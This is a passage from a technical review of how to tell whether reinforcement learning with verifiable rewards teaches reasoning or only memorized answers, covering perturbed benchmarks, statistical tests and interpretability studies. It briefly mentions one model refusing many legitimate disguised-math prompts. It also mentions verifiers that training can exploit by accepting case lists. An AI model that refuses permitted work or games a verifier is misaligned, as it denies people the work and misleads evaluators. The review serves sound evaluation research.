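| High and flat | Still rising | Continue, but check whether the gain is only formatting |
| High and flat | Flat | Stop, or change the problems |
| Near zero | Near zero | Continue only if correct rollouts are becoming more common, and otherwise make the problems easier or give partial credit |

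The puzzle-program run in the last row is an exception to the three-epoch rule. It would have failed the rule during its long plateau, but its model had not memorized anything yet.

Training on new problems is usually a better use of computing time than making more passes over the old ones. *RLVE* (2025) started from a 1.5B model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU hours on the same problems raised its average on six benchmarks by 0.49 points. Switching instead to programs that generate new problems and adapt their difficulty to the model raised the average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, more than 20 times the gain per GPU hour.

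## Testing the trained model on altered problems

Held-out problems can't rule out recall if the base model saw the whole collection they came from, including the answers. Changing the problems so that the old answers are wrong avoids this, because a model that recalls an old answer fails, while a model that works out the new one should still succeed.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) altered competition problems in this way. One problem asks for x + y, given positive x and y with y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². The second equation makes x three times y, so y = 9, x = 27 and the answer is 36. Changing 4y² to 9y² makes x four times y and the answer 80. For any N ≥ 1 in place of the 4, the answer is (√N + 1)²(√N + 2), so a program can generate new versions of the problem and grade the model's answers.

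### What each kind of change can detect

| Change | Is a memorized answer now wrong? | What a drop may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Yes | Stored or recalled answers | Harder arithmetic |
| New names or wording | No | Dependence on the exact text | Unclear wording |
| An added irrelevant clause | No | A habit of using every number in the question | Doubt about whether the clause matters |
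| A small change that calls for a different method | Yes | A memorized method used where it doesn't fit | The new method is harder |

A model that still recognizes a question after a change of names can recite the old answer and be right. The same goes for an irrelevant clause. New numbers catch recited answers but not memorized methods, because the old method still works. Only a change of method tests for those. (Renaming the trains in the rule-finding tasks was a different kind of test, since it checked a rule the model had already written.)

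### New numbers in grade-school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made this kind of test widely known. They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 altered sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the altered sets. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. They saw contamination as one possible reason for the higher scores on the original questions, and suggested more broadly that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

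Scores also varied from one altered set to another. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. This is weak evidence of fragile reasoning. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone.

"GSM-Symbolic" also tested models on math problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. The mistake looks like the result of a heuristic that turns each number in the question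 into a step of the calculation, rather than of a lookup table, which wouldn't fail in this way.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has weakened the main one. All 25 models faced the same 100 original questions, so if those were a little easier than the altered ones, nearly every model would show a drop. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the altered questions did contain larger numbers. It retested 20 of the models, comparing each question with its own variants, and found a statistically significant change in only eight, compared with about one expected by chance. After it also accounted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

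The remaining drops had several apparent causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests calculation errors. Gemma 2B did better with a prompt that made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. They used only 100 templates, so a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. All the models they tested are small and old.

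### A change that calls for a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for memorized methods. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions, one simple and one hard, of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems, all with new answers. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different method even though it looks almost the same as the original problem.

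In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. That leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it reduced the question to the original one and answered 1/12.

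The last two columns of the table below separate problems in MATH's public training set, which developers often train on, from those in its test set.

| Model | Original, % | Simple, % | Hard, % | Original to simple, training-set problems (points) | Original to simple, test-set problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 | −7.3 | +0.9 |
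| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | −9.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | −25.0 | +2.6 |

The developers of the first three models used reinforcement learning. Every model does much worse on the hard versions, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are harder problems, so the drop doesn't measure memorization. They read 20 errors per model, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorized methods or assumptions.

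The last two columns are better evidence, because the annotators altered both groups of problems in the same way. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training-set problems but 7.3% of their simple versions, while its score on test-set problems rose slightly. Memorization of the training problems can explain that contrast, whereas harder variants would have lowered the test-set score too. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL shows a milder form of the contrast, with a net loss of 12 problems out of 164. The study didn't test the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether SFT or reinforcement learning was responsible.

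### How much of a drop comes from RLVR

To find out what RLVR contributed, researchers also have to test the base model on the original and altered problems. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Original problems | Altered problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Trained model | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Gain from training | 24 points | 16 points | |

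On altered problems, the trained model's score drops by 16 points and the base model's by 8, so training accounts for at most part of the trained model's drop. The gain from training shrinks from 24 points to 16, which means a third of it doesn't carry over.

That third could come from storage or recall, or it could have nothing to do with memory. If a quarter of the altered problems were faulty and unsolvable, the base model would score 37.5% and the trained model 55.5%. The gain would shrink by a quarter, to 18 points, even though neither model had memorized anything. Altering held-out problems in the same way helps tell these cases apart. Faulty or harder variants should shrink the gain on both sets, while answers stored during RLVR would shrink it only on the training problems.

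The part of the gain that does carry over isn't necessarily new mathematical skill either, since better formatting helps on altered problems too.

Yao and colleagues tested base and trained models on up to five versions of each problem. They recommend a strict score that counts a problem only if the model solves every version. This exaggerates the drop, because a model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version solves all five only 59% of the time. They report average relative drops for RL-trained 7B models of 47.9% on AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME), 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. Those averages match the published scores only if they include the base model. Without it, the average drop on AMC 2023 is 38.5%.

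Their loose score, the average over all versions, is fairer for this purpose. The next table gives each trained model's gain over its base model in points, calculated from the loose scores, first on the original problems and then on the altered ones.

| Trained model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.7 → 31.7 | 23.2 → 14.4 | 4.4 → 5.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 24.5 → 29.5 | 13.0 → 12.5 | 7.7 → 8.3 |
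| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.9 → 58.3 | 42.9 → 43.0 | 33.8 → 29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 53.3 → 46.5 | 46.8 → 39.0 | 23.0 → 22.4 |

(The table leaves out three 7B models whose training also included imitating worked solutions.)

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the gain grew or shrank by less than a point. The models' gains therefore mostly did not depend on the original numbers, which is evidence against the idea that RLVR mainly stored answers or brought out ones already stored. The clearest exception is Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024, which lost 38% of its gain. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete some of those problems from a fragment, so recall is a plausible explanation. But SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, trained from the same base model, lost almost none of its gain on the same problems. With 30 problems per contest and one unusual result among twelve, chance alone may explain Oat-Zero-7B's loss.

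The comparison may also understate the losses. The replacement numbers for the problem about x and y include the original 4, so at least one "altered" version can be identical to the original. The totals for the two AIME contests suggest that the problems nobody could turn into templates stayed in the altered sets unchanged.

Four much stronger models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, lost less than 2% of their loose score on AMC 2023, about 3–6% on AIME 2024 and 7–8% on AIME 2025. If recall were the main cause, the drop should be smallest on AIME 2025, the newest contest, which the models had the least chance to memorize. These results fit better with the explanation that the altered problems are harder than the originals.

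*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) tests models on problems that differ from the training problems by increasing degrees. It compares reinforcement learning with SFT at the point where both have memorized the training problems equally well. After reinforcement learning, the normalized gain was 39.0% on the closest variants and 13.6% on problems retold with a different story. After SFT, it was 21.9% and 3.0%. Reinforcement learning still gave gains of 12.3% and 16.8% on the two most distant kinds of problem. Both methods therefore helped most on problems close to the training problems, but more of the gain carried over after reinforcement learning.

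### A paired test

A shrinking gain is a difference between differences, so it is noisier than any single score. Comparing each problem with its own variants removes much of that noise, because a hard problem is usually hard in every version. A suitable test has four steps:

1. Sample several answers from both models to each original problem and to several altered versions of it.
2. For each problem, subtract the gain on the altered versions from the gain on the original. If training raised the success rate from 50% to 100% on the original and from 40% to 50% on the altered versions, the lost gain is 50 − 10 = 40 points.
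3. Average the lost gain over all problems. In the invented example this gives 8 points.
4. Draw a new set of problems at random from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of a problem together, and compute the average again. Do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results shows how uncertain the average is.

Długosz and colleagues resampled their templates in the same way. Treating 50 versions of one question as 50 separate questions would make the result look much more certain than it is.

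The precision of the estimate depends most on the number of problems. Suppose the lost gain varies between problems with a standard deviation of 60 points. With 30 problems, the size of an AIME contest, the standard error is 11 points, which is larger than the effect in the example. With 200 problems, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the 95% range just includes zero. With 500, it is 2.7 points, and the range is about 3 to 13. Sampling more answers per problem also helps, but it can't make up for having few problems.

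The test is unreliable if the altered problems are flawed. New numbers can make a clear question ambiguous. If four friends share 12 apples, each gets three, but with five friends the answer could be 2.4 or "two each, with two left over". Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided this by requiring numbers that divide evenly, and they reviewed every question that fewer than two models got right. In *MATH-Perturb*, a second person checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every case where o1-mini disagreed with the recorded answer.

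Before seeing any results, researchers should also decide how far the variants may depart from the originals, because they could otherwise choose a setting that gives the large or small drop in accuracy they want. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote grade-school problems under six filter settings that required progressively larger changes in meaning. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% at the loosest setting and 14.0% at the strictest, and GPT-4.1's fell by 2.8% and 12.2%.

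### Results for newer models

Models that score equally on the original problems can score very differently on altered ones. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to work out what short programs do with a given input, using 684 programs from a public benchmark and ten new inputs for each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% on the original inputs. On the new ones, GPT-5.2 lost more than 19 points, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, so the new inputs were not too hard for a strong model. Either memorized outputs or careless tracing of less familiar inputs would explain GPT-5.2's drop, and without its base model for comparison, nobody can tell what reinforcement learning contributed.

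Familiar phrasing also seems to help current models. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote textbook computer science problems. On problems that have fast exact methods, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% to 56.4%. On one group, about finding sets of points in a network where every pair is connected or no pair is, it fell from 99.0% to 46.7%. The paper attributes part of the drop to the loss of recognizable textbook wording. However, the agents were trying to make the problems harder, and the comparison uses their final versions, so it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of added difficulty.

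In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of AIME problems without changing any numbers, so that the mathematics stayed equally difficult. They reversed words, wrote the text in zigzags or mixed two problems together, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the changes well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. The open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

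Results on encoded problems are weak evidence for or against memorized answers. A model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can still recall its answer. Failure may only reflect trouble with the decoding. Running out of space also counted as a failure, so a model could fail because its decoding was long, even if its mathematics was sound.

### Inconsistency on easy questions

Altered versions can also show whether a model is reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The questions are easy for most people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new starting questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

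The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of problems correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet each of the five could solve every problem family at least some of the time.

The gap is not evidence of memorization. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The starting questions were new, so the models had no stored answers to them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is different from reciting an old answer. Failing on some repeats of the same prompt is slight evidence against a lookup table, which would tend to give the same answer each time. Because of the selection, the scores also don't measure how often these models fail on easy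 questions in general.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

RLVR can tie a skill to the wording of the training prompt without tying it to particular problems. Aissi, Romac and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), using agents that move through a text-based grid or do simulated household tasks. They wrote the same information in four ways: on separate lines, in a different order, with tags around each part, and as ordinary prose.

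After reinforcement learning on the first format alone, two Flan-T5 models completed more than 90% of household tasks, up from at most 45% before training. Their success rate fell noticeably when the same information came in another format. The agents in this study are small by current standards, with between 78 million and 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for newer models. Lin and colleagues had found a similar effect after SFT, when the prompt renamed the moves in a puzzle.

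Much stronger models are still somewhat sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to prompts. GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the largest loss among the frontier models and settings tested, although its thinking and standard modes scored about the same on clean text. Scores fell most on grade-school mathematics. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption, but it compares two modes of a finished model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

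A test on altered problems should therefore give the base and trained models the same set of prompt wordings, on both original and altered problems, and include at least one wording not used in training. If the trained model loses its gain on the original problems when the prompt changes, the cause is the wording, not the altered numbers. Varying the prompt during training may help. Aissi and colleagues instead kept training on one format but added a loss term that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats, which made the agents more robust to new wording.

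## Looking inside the network for stored answers

A model that can solve altered versions of a problem may still output a stored answer to the original. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to find out how it produced an answer.

### Tools for reading and changing a network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28). For each token, it carries a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds its output to them. One part of a layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens. The other part, a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Many researchers think the MLPs store most of a model's knowledge.

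| Tool | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier on the activations | Whether they contain some piece of information |
| Logit lens | Apply the model's last step, which turns activations into words, to an earlier layer | Which words the model favours at that point |
| Activation patching | Overwrite some activations with those from another input or another model | Whether those activations affect the answer |
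| Weight reset | Return some layers of a trained model to their base weights | Whether the trained behaviour depends on changes to those layers |
| Steering | Strengthen, weaken or switch off chosen neurons | Whether those neurons affect the answer |

Probes and the logit lens only read the network, and they can pick up information that the model never uses. Supporting a claim about what causes an answer requires one of the other three methods.

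### The search for a recall circuit

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues used all five tools on a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. This version had still improved on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues suspected that the training had made the model recall memorized answers, and tried to find where in the network this happened.

They first measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Over 150 steps of training on wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both became less predictable.

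Yan and colleagues take this split as a sign that the model was linking questions directly to stored answers. But RLVR rewards only what the model writes after the question, so its predictions of the question text could get worse even if it isn't recalling answers. Answers can also become more predictable because the model has got better at solving the problems.

To look for a location, they sorted the problems into two groups. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if it was right both times. (The first group are only suspects, since a model can improve on a problem for many reasons.)

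They then copied activations from the trained model into the base model and measured how much of the improvement this recovered. Copying MLP activations recovered more than copying attention activations. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then fell sharply at layer 21. In Llama, copying recovered almost none of the improvement at any layer. Other measurements pointed to the same region; a probe, for example, best distinguished suspect from stable problems at layer 20. Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt to the resulting signal.

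They tested this by resetting the MLP weights in those layers. The table shows accuracy on the suspect problems from MATH-500 and Minerva.

| Model | MATH-500 suspects, % | Minerva suspects, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 78 | 50 |
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 randomized | 34 | – |
| Base, with trained layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
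| Base, with trained layers 18–22 | – | 46 |

Resetting layers hardly changed accuracy on stable problems. On suspect problems from LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, accuracy stayed at 70% no matter which layers were reset.

Yan and colleagues repeated the main test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 38 suspect MATH-500 problems. Resetting layers 18 to 20 cut the model's accuracy from 39.5% (15 problems) to 2.6% (one problem).

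### Why the suspect problems would get worse anyway

The suspect problems are, by definition, ones on which the trained model beat the base model. Returning some of the trained model's layers to their base weights makes it more like the base model, so its score should fall from 98% towards 78% whatever caused the improvement. If the changes to layers 18 to 20 contributed to better formatting, undoing them would produce the same drop as if they had contributed to recall.

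The selection was also loose. The base model was supposed to have failed these problems, yet it solved 78% of them on a second test. Yan and colleagues attribute this to existing contamination, but unlucky first attempts would produce the same result, since the sorting used only one attempt per MATH-500 problem. The 1.5B replication reproduced the effect but had the same selection problem, since the trained model solved only 15 of the 38 problems it had supposedly learned to solve.

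Several of the comparisons don't address this problem:

- Both models already solve the stable problems, so there is no improvement for a reset to undo.
- Llama's accuracy stayed low throughout, so there was little improvement to locate. This control shows that the tools don't find the pattern in every model, but it can't separate recall from other causes of improvement.
- Randomizing layers 18 to 20 shows that the model needs them, which would probably be true of many layers.
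- Resetting layers 21 and 22 did less harm, but that is two layers against three. Per layer, the losses on MATH-500 were 3 and 4 points, and on Minerva 5 and 5.3. A reset of three layers elsewhere in the network would be a better comparison.

LiveMathBench is the control that addresses it, because Yan and colleagues chose its suspect problems in the same way and the resets did not hurt performance on them. If all improvements depended on layers 18 to 20, performance on these problems should have fallen too. However, the group was probably small, since the trained model solved only 21 of 100 LiveMathBench problems in a later test. The control also works only if the trained model clearly outperformed the base model on those problems when retested.

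The same benchmark also provides evidence against the theory. Changes to these layers had more effect on its stable problems than on its suspect ones, the reverse of the pattern on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of problems. But if the layers matter for clean problems that the model could always solve, they do more than recall leaked answers.

Results on a second contaminated model, Qwen3-8B, are mixed. It could also complete old benchmark problems from fragments, and the logit lens showed a similar rise and fall in the probability of the answer. But activation patching showed no peak in its middle layers, and the result resembled those for Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that contamination had a weaker effect on this model.

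### The selective audit

Yan and colleagues also built a test for individual answers. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and if the score is high enough, the test halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. If the model then no longer gives the right answer, that answer counts as dependent on the shortcut.

| Problems | Test fired | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
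| MATH-500 suspects | 79 of 128 | 100 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21 | 21 |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7 | 7 |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36 | 35 |

The unchanged scores on fresh problems offer limited reassurance, because the test almost never changed the network on those problems. Only 3 of 330 fresh problems exceeded the firing threshold, partly because the researchers set it so that about 1% of a set of control questions would. The probe clearly separates many suspect problems from fresh ones, but it could be detecting differences in style or difficulty.

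The suspect problems include only those the trained model answered correctly, so its score starts at 100% and any harmful disturbance can only lower it. The test lacks a comparison that halves 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same problems. Even if every lost answer came from memory, the test removed only 19 of 128 correct answers.

Steering neurons in both directions avoids part of this difficulty, since selection can't explain a gain in accuracy. Strengthening chosen neurons in layer 18 raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8 points, with no consistent effect on clean problems. But the selection method favoured neurons that promote the words of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy even if the model hadn't memorised the problem.

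Two of the published examples show how hard it is to recognize recall. In the first, the model must turn −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 into the form a < x < b and give a + b. The logit lens shows the right answer, 4, appearing in the later layers, which Yan and colleagues describe as retrieval. But the model had just written out a full and correct derivation, from −1 < x < 5 to −1 + 5 = 4. In a second attempt, it answered 3, although the later layers still promoted 4. This time the model had written code that adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, which gives −1 + 4 = 3, so 4 was already in its working as the faulty upper bound. Both answers follow from what the model wrote, so neither requires a stored answer.

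The second example looks more like recall. The problem asks for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the answer is 2. When the researchers strengthened the chosen neurons threefold, the model wrote partial sums that climbed to 2.519, then wrote that they were approaching 2, which is the right answer but contradicts its working. However, the researchers had chosen the neurons partly for promoting the correct answer, so the 2 may have come from the intervention.

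The study gives good evidence that changes in the middle layers contribute to this model's higher score, but only weak evidence that those layers trigger stored answers. The second claim would be more convincing if the study had used the partial-prompt test to select problems whose answers the model may have stored, then compared them with other problems that improved equally. The model was also trained with spurious rewards. Correct rewards favour sound methods as well as recalled answers, so the same layers may play a different part in ordinary RLVR.

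### Lookup tables inside a general method

One network can contain both a lookup table and an algorithm, so looking for just one or the other can be misleading. The small networks that learned modular addition kept their memorized answers for thousands of epochs while the algorithm formed.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a copy of the model in which features replace the neurons. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features promote which others, and checked the results by changing the features in the original model.

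To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a result near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5.
3. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature in the second step is an entry in a lookup table, but this table, like the one used in schoolbook addition, lists pairs of digits instead of whole problems. Finding a table in a network is therefore not evidence that the network hasn't learned an algorithm. The conclusion depends on whether the table's entries are reusable parts or particular problems.

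Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model reuses this feature outside arithmetic. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored citation would not explain why the last digit changed to match the new sum.

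When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it used an algorithm.

A method and a shortcut can contribute to the same answer, and the answer alone is not enough to tell them apart. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while another links Dallas to Austin more directly. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer Sacramento, so the two-step path did influence the answer.

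Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give a less orderly picture of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used activation patching on Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J to find the neurons behind answers to short calculations such as 226 − 68. In the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

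Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Since several rules support each answer, the model often still answered correctly without one of them. Damage to a table of separate answers would not follow numerical patterns.

The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. RLVR might be able to correct a weakness like this by strengthening existing rules, although the study didn't test that.

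In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose something closer to an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and suggest that the models add by rotating it, much as the modular-addition network adds angles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. The two groups disagree about how unified the method is, but neither describes a lookup table of whole problems.

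### Networks before and after ordinary RLVR

Studies of RLVR with correct rewards mostly find that it changes how a model uses existing abilities. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares nine pairs of models, four of them trained with reinforcement learning. It tries to reconstruct the difference within each pair from reasoning behaviours the base model already has and a rule for when to use them. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracked attention during GRPO and found that parts of it became important and then dropped out. It too concludes that GRPO mostly improves existing pathways.

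In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to teach three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters the best moves in noughts and crosses, a game small enough that all 5,478 legal positions can be listed. The trained models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for untrained models that had to follow the answer format.

The models seem to have learned something closest to a set of heuristics, not a table of positions, although a table could in principle solve this game. They did about as well on test positions that were not rotations or reflections of any training position. They also hadn't learned the board's symmetry, since they made the matching move on rotated or reflected versions of a position only 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on that group of positions.

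Training barely changed what probes could recover from the Qwen2.5-1.5B network. They detected whose turn it was perfectly both before and after, and their scores for strategy and symmetry changed by less than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nagar and Tan then took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied activations from one position to the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other position's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with activations from an unrelated position.

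Training most visibly changed the middle layers, where positions became grouped by how far the game had progressed. Yet patching those layers left the moves unchanged. When searching for recall circuits, the layers where activations differ most may therefore not be the ones that determine the answer.

Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, found the same problem in a Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO on mathematics. They identified features specific to the trained model that reappeared when they repeated the analysis with different random seeds. But in 100 paired tests, the effect of removing these features was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of removing random material of the same size.

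Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a 1B OLMo-2 model at 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They planted errors in its solutions to grade-school problems, such as adding 3 to a number in an early step, and trained probes to detect them. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance in the reasoning before it.

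That could mean training changed only how the model commits to an answer. But the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show what happened before then. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points between the first and last checkpoints, which leaves little improvement to explain. And a model may learn to make fewer errors without changing how it represents them.

Some internal features seem to emerge during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* looked for features that became more closely tied to reasoning words after training on problems of one difficulty level but not the others. It found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. But training on hard problems also often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened features for superficial things, such as the letters that label points in geometry, so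 new features don't necessarily reflect new skills.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares models token by token instead of examining their layers. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but replaced its first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most of what the trained model writes could come from the base model. The result doesn't rule out stored answers, though, because a final answer is only a few tokens long and would easily fit within the 4%.

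### What internal evidence can settle

Changing a network's activations can show whether it adds or recalls a stored answer, which its answers alone can't. Suppose a researcher leaves the question as 256 + 161 but overwrites the activations for 161 with those for 162. A model that adds should now answer 418. A model that has stored 417 as the answer to the whole question might still answer 417 or produce nonsense, but it shouldn't answer 418. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 was a test of this kind.

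Interventions can also show that a model reaches the same answer in two ways, and how much each contributes. This matters for RLVR because training might strengthen both a stored answer and a method for computing it.

Long written solutions need a different version of the test. By the last line, the model can usually copy the answer from its own working, so researchers learn little about where the answer came from by intervening there. They could instead change a number early in the working and let the model continue. If the final answer is still correct when the altered working implies a different one, the model may have retrieved a stored answer, although it may also have corrected the error.

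Internal evidence is much weaker at showing that a network contains no stored answers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. The most useful experiment would apply these interventions to a model trained with correct rewards, comparing problems it practised many times with similar ones absent from both its pretraining and its RLVR.

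## Judging a reported capability gain

Most people who read about a gain from RLVR can't look inside the model. They have one score from before training, one from after, and often only a short description of how the developers measured them. But they can test many of the other explanations for the gain by measuring both models again under different conditions.

### Five checks in order

An audit should start with the easiest checks, since writing a new prompt takes far less work than writing a new set of problems. Each check applies to whatever gain remains after the checks before it.

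| Check | What it rules out if the gain survives | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the base model a fair prompt and marking program | Better formatting | Extra attempts, recall or storage |
| Give both models the same number of attempts and the same length limit | Extra search by the trained model | Recall or storage |
| Use problems written after the developers stopped collecting data | Memorized answers | Memorized methods for familiar types of problem |
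| Alter the problems so that the old answer or method fails | Reciting that answer or method | A heuristic that also covers the altered versions |
| Try a related task | A skill tied to one kind of problem | Better formatting, if the baseline on the new task is unfair |

None of this helps if the verifier accepts a list of cases in place of a rule, so the auditor should mark the answers with a stricter verifier than the one used in training.

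### Understated baselines

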